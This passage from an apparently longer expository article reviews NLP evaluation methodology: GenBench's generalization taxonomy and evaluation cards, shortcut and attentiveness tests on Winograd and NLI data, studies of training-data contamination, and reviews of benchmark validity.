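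The GenBench team also found experiments that seemed poorly suited to their stated purpose. More than 20% of the practically motivated studies used artificially partitioned natural data or fully generated data. Compositional tests relied mainly on fully generated data, yet their most common motivation was practical, and the team knew of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks. But an artificial split can be realistic. For example, a company whose customers write long messages has a practical reason to test on long sentences. The studies behind the 20% figure therefore ought to justify their setup, and some may be able to.

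### Weaknesses of the review and the labels

The keyword search makes some of these shares unreliable. Researchers who work across languages often write "transfer" instead of "generalization", and the team says its search was also poorly suited to finding fairness studies. The 3% is therefore a share of papers that use a particular word, and is a poor measure of how much attention NLP researchers give to fairness.

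The motivation labels depend on what researchers said about their own work. Two groups could run the same compositional experiment, one because people generalize this way and the other to improve a product, and their experiments would get different labels in the review. The axis is defined this way, but a mismatch between motivation and method may therefore reflect only a badly written introduction. GenBench's FAQ allows one motivation per experiment, so the labels don't show when researchers had several.

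The review also puts every combination of multiple shifts into one category. An experiment with new labels in fine-tuning and new topics in the test gets the same shift category as one where new topics appear twice. Authors can preserve the distinction on the evaluation cards by recording each shift and its locus separately.

The taxonomy also does not record how large a shift is, a gap the team acknowledges. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to record it. The study took pairs of setups in which one was significantly better on a base dataset, then checked how often that setup stayed significantly better on altered datasets. The advantage usually remained after a simple change of vocabulary but was much less likely to remain after a very strong shift.

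Measuring the size of a shift is difficult because nobody can write down $p(x)$ for natural text. Even deciding whether a shift exists requires some convention. GenBench says there "probably is" always a covariate shift between pretraining and fine-tuning, but does not mark it, since a label that applied to every study would distinguish none of them. Shift labels thus mostly record the difference that researchers set out to study. This works well enough when researchers chose both datasets. When the training data are secret, they can only label the shift "assumed", whether the test is full of material the model has already seen or is entirely new to it.

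Hupkes and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that a model trained on an enormous amount of English might not need complex forms of generalization, because almost everything users ask might be close to its training data. They don't take a side, but they ask researchers who believe this about their own setting to say so and explain why.

### Recommendations and uptake

The team recommends that authors state their motivation, check that the experiment suits it and publish a card. They also want more work on fairness and on languages other than English, more tests that cover every stage of training, and more studies comparing the results of different test designs. For models with unknown training data, they suggest learning from experiments on people, whose past experience is also outside the researcher's control. The team notes that this analogy has limits. A psychologist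 can be almost certain that an adult has never had to inflect a particular made-up word, but nobody can assume this of a model trained on much of the internet.

GenBench has held two workshops, both at EMNLP, a major NLP conference. The first took place in Singapore on 6 December 2023. Its proceedings, GenBench (2023), report 11 main papers, 7 papers presenting new tests and 6 extended abstracts. In its call for submissions, GenBench had particularly encouraged tests for fairness, for multilingual generalization and for models with uncontrolled training data. The second workshop took place in Miami in November 2024. Elazar did not help organize either workshop.

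The 2024 GenBench call addressed assumed shifts by asking entrants to measure them. Entrants had to choose from three well-known tests: MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and SiQA (questions about social situations). They then had to devise a way to measure how far the test differs from one of three public training collections, and produce a version of at least 200 examples that differs more. They could search the collections with What's in My Big Data, a tool from a project that Elazar led. The measurements apply only to models trained on those collections, so they cannot show what a commercial model with secret training data has seen.

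One comparative study of the kind recommended weakens confidence in the taxonomy's second axis, the type of generalization. In *The validity of evaluation results assessing concurrence across compositionality benchmarks*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes examined whether tests of compositional generalization rank models similarly. A shared data source predicted the ranking better than a shared interpretation of compositionality. The choice of words in the data could also strongly affect the conclusions. Two experiments marked "compositional" on their cards may therefore rank different models first.

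Later papers have adopted parts of the taxonomy. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling*, for example, uses its definitions of covariate, label and full shift. It is unclear how many papers have included a card. The project seems to have slowed. In September 2025, the newest item on the GenBench home page was from July 2024, and there was no sign of a revised taxonomy. In January 2026, the ACL Anthology's page for the series, *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)*, listed proceedings only for 2023 and 2024.

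The term "evaluation card" has since gained a second meaning. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a reporting scheme that sorts benchmarks under 18 tags, such as law, safety and robustness. These tags come from a different taxonomy and do not cover distribution shift.

*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) takes a different approach to unknown training data. Its benchmark rewrites prompts without changing their meaning, for instance by making them more polite or adding irregular spacing, and measures how stable a model's answers are. Researchers don't need to know what the model was trained on, because they have both versions of the prompt and can compare the answers. The benchmark also records the strength of each change, which GenBench does not. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly stable, so the measure cannot replace accuracy.

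## Checking whether a score reflects the capability it names

An evaluation card describes a test but doesn't show whether a high score means that the model has the skill in question. Readers can better judge that by asking whether the model relies on a shortcut, whether the test questions were in its training data, and whether the test measures the skill it is named for. Elazar has led or joined studies of the first two questions, and other researchers have reviewed the third. His papers do not combine these checks into one procedure.

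### Does the model rely on a shortcut?

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 examples that experts wrote to test common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", the model must identify what "it" refers to. A paired sentence replaces *large* with *small*, which changes the answer to the suitcase. By 2021, models fine-tuned on WinoGrande, a much larger crowdsourced collection of the same kind, were close to human performance. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that this might not reflect progress in common sense.

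They began with the scoring. Researchers usually marked each sentence separately. The team instead gave each group of related examples its worst score:

$$\mathrm{groupScore}(x_i) = \min_j f(x_{ij})$$

Here $f(x_{ij})$ is the score on example $j$ of group $i$. For twin sentences, a model gets a point only if it answers both correctly, the same all-or-nothing rule as in contrast consistency. Random guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%.

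The team also made two shortened versions of each sentence that should be impossible to solve. One leaves out both candidates ("doesn't fit into because it is too large") and the other keeps only the part with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, so a score above chance suggests that it can find the answer without the intended reasoning. The table shows the results for RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. The middle row excludes 37 Winograd examples that earlier researchers had flagged as solvable by simple word association.

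| Test set | Full sentences, scored singly | Full sentences, scored in pairs | No candidates, in pairs | Pronoun part only, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 89.7 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 33.9 |
| Winograd, filtered | 89.5 | 79.1 | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| WinoGrande | 71.5 | 58.5 | 31.1 | 22.3 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

A model that gets 89.7% of Winograd sentences right, with independent errors, would get both twins right about 80% of the time, so the ten-point drop from single to paired scoring is not evidence of shortcuts. The mutilated sentences are better evidence, but someone who knows what suitcases are for could also work out what "doesn't fit into because it is too large" must mean. When the team trained the same model with a different objective, its score without the candidates fell from 40.4 to 29.8, while its paired score on full sentences rose slightly, to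 80.9. The model could evidently do as well on the full sentences while relying less on whatever cues the first version had picked up.

To see what models had learned before fine-tuning, Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the twin sentences. The model then had to choose between *large* and *small* for "the trophy is too ...". The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got both twins right in 20.8% of WinoGrande pairs, and they concluded that all the models performed randomly on this test.

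That conclusion is too harsh on ALBERT. It got 58.7% of the single sentences right, which together with the paired score implies that it chose the same word for both twins in about 76% of pairs and got both wrong in only 3%. When it chose different words, it got both right about six times in seven, while a random guesser would do so half the time. The paper doesn't break the scores down this way.

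Mutilated sentences can show that a test contains shortcuts, but a model trained on full examples may not use them. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, devised a more direct check, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, which they published at a conference in 2024. For a premise and hypothesis, it works as follows:

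1. Keep the examples for which the model predicts entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with one from another example, chosen at random.
3. Count how often the model's prediction changes.

When the premise is replaced with a random, unrelated one, the correct label should be neutral, so a model that reads the premise should change its answer. The model's attentiveness is the share of predictions that change, averaged over five random replacements. No one has to write new examples, but someone has to check that the random pairs are unrelated. The team labelled 50 pairs by hand for each dataset and found that the assumption held for 92% to 100% of pairs in the datasets they kept. They dropped SNLI because it held for only 70%. SNLI's photo captions mention the same kinds of people so often that a random premise can still contradict the hypothesis.

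Models fine-tuned on RTE, a small inference dataset, had attentiveness scores of 97% to 100%, compared with 47% to 82% on MultiNLI. In reading comprehension, models that saw only part of the input did well, yet models trained on the full input were more than 95% attentive. A shortcut in the data is therefore weak evidence that a given model uses it. Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a model uses the shortcut either. When the team added swapped pairs to T5-large's training data, its attentiveness on MultiNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

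The most surprising result came from GPT-3, which the team did not fine-tune. They put worked examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt instead. On MultiNLI, more demonstrations made it more accurate and less attentive:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized the dataset's labels, which would help on the original pairs but not on the swapped ones. Memorization alone doesn't explain why it scored only 53.7% without demonstrations. Demonstrations may also have made GPT-3 more likely to label two sentences as related. A model that labels most pairs neutral will seem attentive even if it processes the sentences poorly. But when the team used a prompt in which half the demonstrations were neutral, attentiveness was still only 69.3%,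 so a bias toward labeling sentences as related can't easily account for the whole drop.

They also warn that a model could score almost perfectly on their test by looking for words the two sentences share, because randomly paired sentences share few. They therefore recommend reporting attentiveness alongside accuracy.

The models in both studies are long out of date, and their scores don't show how current models perform. But paired tests still expose faults in newer models, as the 2026 mechanics problems did with GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

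### Has the model met the test before?

Articles about the Winograd challenge often use the trophy sentence as an example. The 2021 team found it on several websites, two of which were in a web crawl that RoBERTa's developers reportedly used for training. RoBERTa may therefore have succeeded on the mutilated versions of that sentence because it had memorized the original. This is an example of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test examples or close equivalents.

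*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), from a project Elazar led, searched four public training collections for examples from 82 test sets. It counted an example as contaminated if all parts of its input, such as the premise and the hypothesis, appeared in the same document. Fifteen test sets had at least 5% of their examples in one or more of the collections. RedPajama, one of the four, contained more than half the examples from eight of these test sets, including all of those from COPA, a test of cause and effect. The search did not find the other 67 test sets. It found Winograd sentences but no WinoGrande examples. The search looks for exact copies of the input and does not check whether the answer also appears.

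Elazar also co-edited the proceedings of a 2024 workshop on contamination, which asked researchers to submit evidence to a public database. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) summarize 566 entries from 23 contributors in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*. They report "91 contaminated sources" in the abstract, but list 42 sources (training collections and models) and 91 datasets in the body. About a quarter of the entries report no contamination. The rest count any overlap above zero as contamination, and the team calls the evidence hardly comparable because the detection methods vary so much.

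Even so, the database matters for contrast sets because its entries for GPT-4 include development or test examples from IMDb and DROP, which supplied the originals for two of the 2020 contrast sets. A gap between GPT-4's scores on the originals and the edits could therefore partly reflect memorization of the originals. The entries also include WinoGrande, so a test's absence from four public collections does not show that a commercial model wasn't trained on it.

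The effect of contamination on scores varies widely. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of the Natural Questions test was contaminated, with virtually no effect on scores. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it estimates 95% contamination and a gain of 26 to 41 points. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models in the first Llama family generally gained more from the same amount of contamination.

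Searches for copied text miss reworded questions. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, point to translation as one way this can happen. In the 51 multilingual benchmarks they audited, 56% of the dataset-language pairs were translated from English. A model trained on the English test may do better on the translation, even though the two share almost no text.

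In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data for rewordings of test questions in the same language. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that differs in wording from a test question but teaches a model enough to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later training data. They represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, retrieved the items closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates.

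Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. The team calls its figures lower bounds because the judge missed many duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample, and with hundreds of candidates per problem, even a small error rate can produce a false match. A second model rechecked the matches to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the close matches the team sampled were duplicates.

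The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but accuracy on a related test, TrueDetective, hardly changed. The team calls this shallow generalization, meaning that gains extend to unseen questions in the same test but not to related tests. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective from the start, so the flat score is weak evidence. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on unseen MBPP problems from 46.4% to 53.6%, and on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model appears to have learned something useful about programming.

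In a more realistic experiment, the team mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell late in training. Four in 10,000 is the team's estimate of the natural rate of duplicates for a single MBPP question, but duplicating 125 questions made MuSR puzzles 5% of the training data. The team found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's real data. The experiment shows that a modest amount of training on one kind of puzzle can raise a score, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

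Finding related text in the training data also doesn't show that a model's answers depend on it. A direct test is to change the text and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, an earlier open model whose developers saved copies at many points in training. The team picked questions the model had just learned to answer, found documents from the latest stretch of training that might have taught it the answers, and replaced them with unrelated ones. They then repeated that stretch, starting from the copy saved before it.

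For simple facts, such as the capital of France, they replaced documents that mentioned both "France" and "Paris". This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of documents, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Accuracy on the newly learned facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above what always giving the most common answer would achieve. Replacing every document that mentioned either name completely prevented the model from learning the facts, but changed 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the edits did not simply damage the model.

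Exam-style questions often have no pair of names to look for, so the team searched for documents with BM25, which matches words, and DPR, which compares learned representations of meaning. On newly learned questions from MMLU, the larger model's accuracy was 84.8% after retraining on the original data. It fell to 46.8% when the team replaced the documents BM25 found and to 57.1% when it replaced those DPR found, compared with a baseline of 26.9%.

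Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that current ways of identifying relevant documents "do not fully explain an LM's abilities and biases". Earlier training could account for some of what is left unexplained, since the model had already trained on a lot of text before the portion they edited. The experiments also cover only small models early in training. Though the paper is not about contamination, it gives a reason to doubt that removing the documents found by a search will remove their subject's influence on a score.

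### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test can measure something narrower than its name suggests, even if the model has never seen it and uses no shortcuts. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Roughly half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition, and only about half justified the claim that they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so some reported wins may be due to chance. The review also found that 38% reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which increases the risk of contamination.

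These figures describe how well researchers documented and analysed their benchmarks. A poorly defined benchmark may still track something useful, but readers can't easily tell from its score what that is. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to publish results for each question. They note that average scores on MMLU have risen, but the average can't show whether models improved, the questions became too easy to separate them, or the answers leaked. Exam designers routinely look for questions on which strong candidates do no better than weak ones, and the same check could find faulty questions in AI benchmarks.

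SWE-bench Verified scores models on fixing real software problems by running tests on their code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems would raise a model's score and faulty tests would lower it, so the overall score could be too high or too low.

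### When a test understates ability

Samuel Bowman, who led the SNLI paper, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers reacting to hype often exaggerate how badly language models fail, for example by citing failures of old models as if they applied to the best current ones. The Winograd and attentiveness studies would be easy to misuse in this way. Spiesberger and colleagues worry about a similar misreading of their own work, saying their results suggest that benchmark gains are "confounded", "not that they are illusory".

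Test selection can have the same effect. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers and found long-running concerns about both random and adversarial tests. Random test sets can overstate how good models are, while tests built to provoke errors reveal weaknesses. They conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose. A contrast set also gives a poor estimate of a model's error rate in ordinary use, because experts choose what to edit and how.

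A model may also have knowledge that a test setup fails to bring out. GPT-3's accuracy on MultiNLI was 53.7% without demonstrations and 77.4% with nine examples in the prompt. In the Winograd study, training on 2,000 examples raised the share of WinoGrande pairs ALBERT solved from 17% to 53%, but another 14,000 raised it only to 64%. Elazar and colleagues took the slow later progress as a sign that large training sets are a poor way to teach common sense. They also allowed that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and needed only to learn how to apply it. The early jump fits that explanation better, since 2,000 examples can hardly have taught it enough facts about the world to triple its score.
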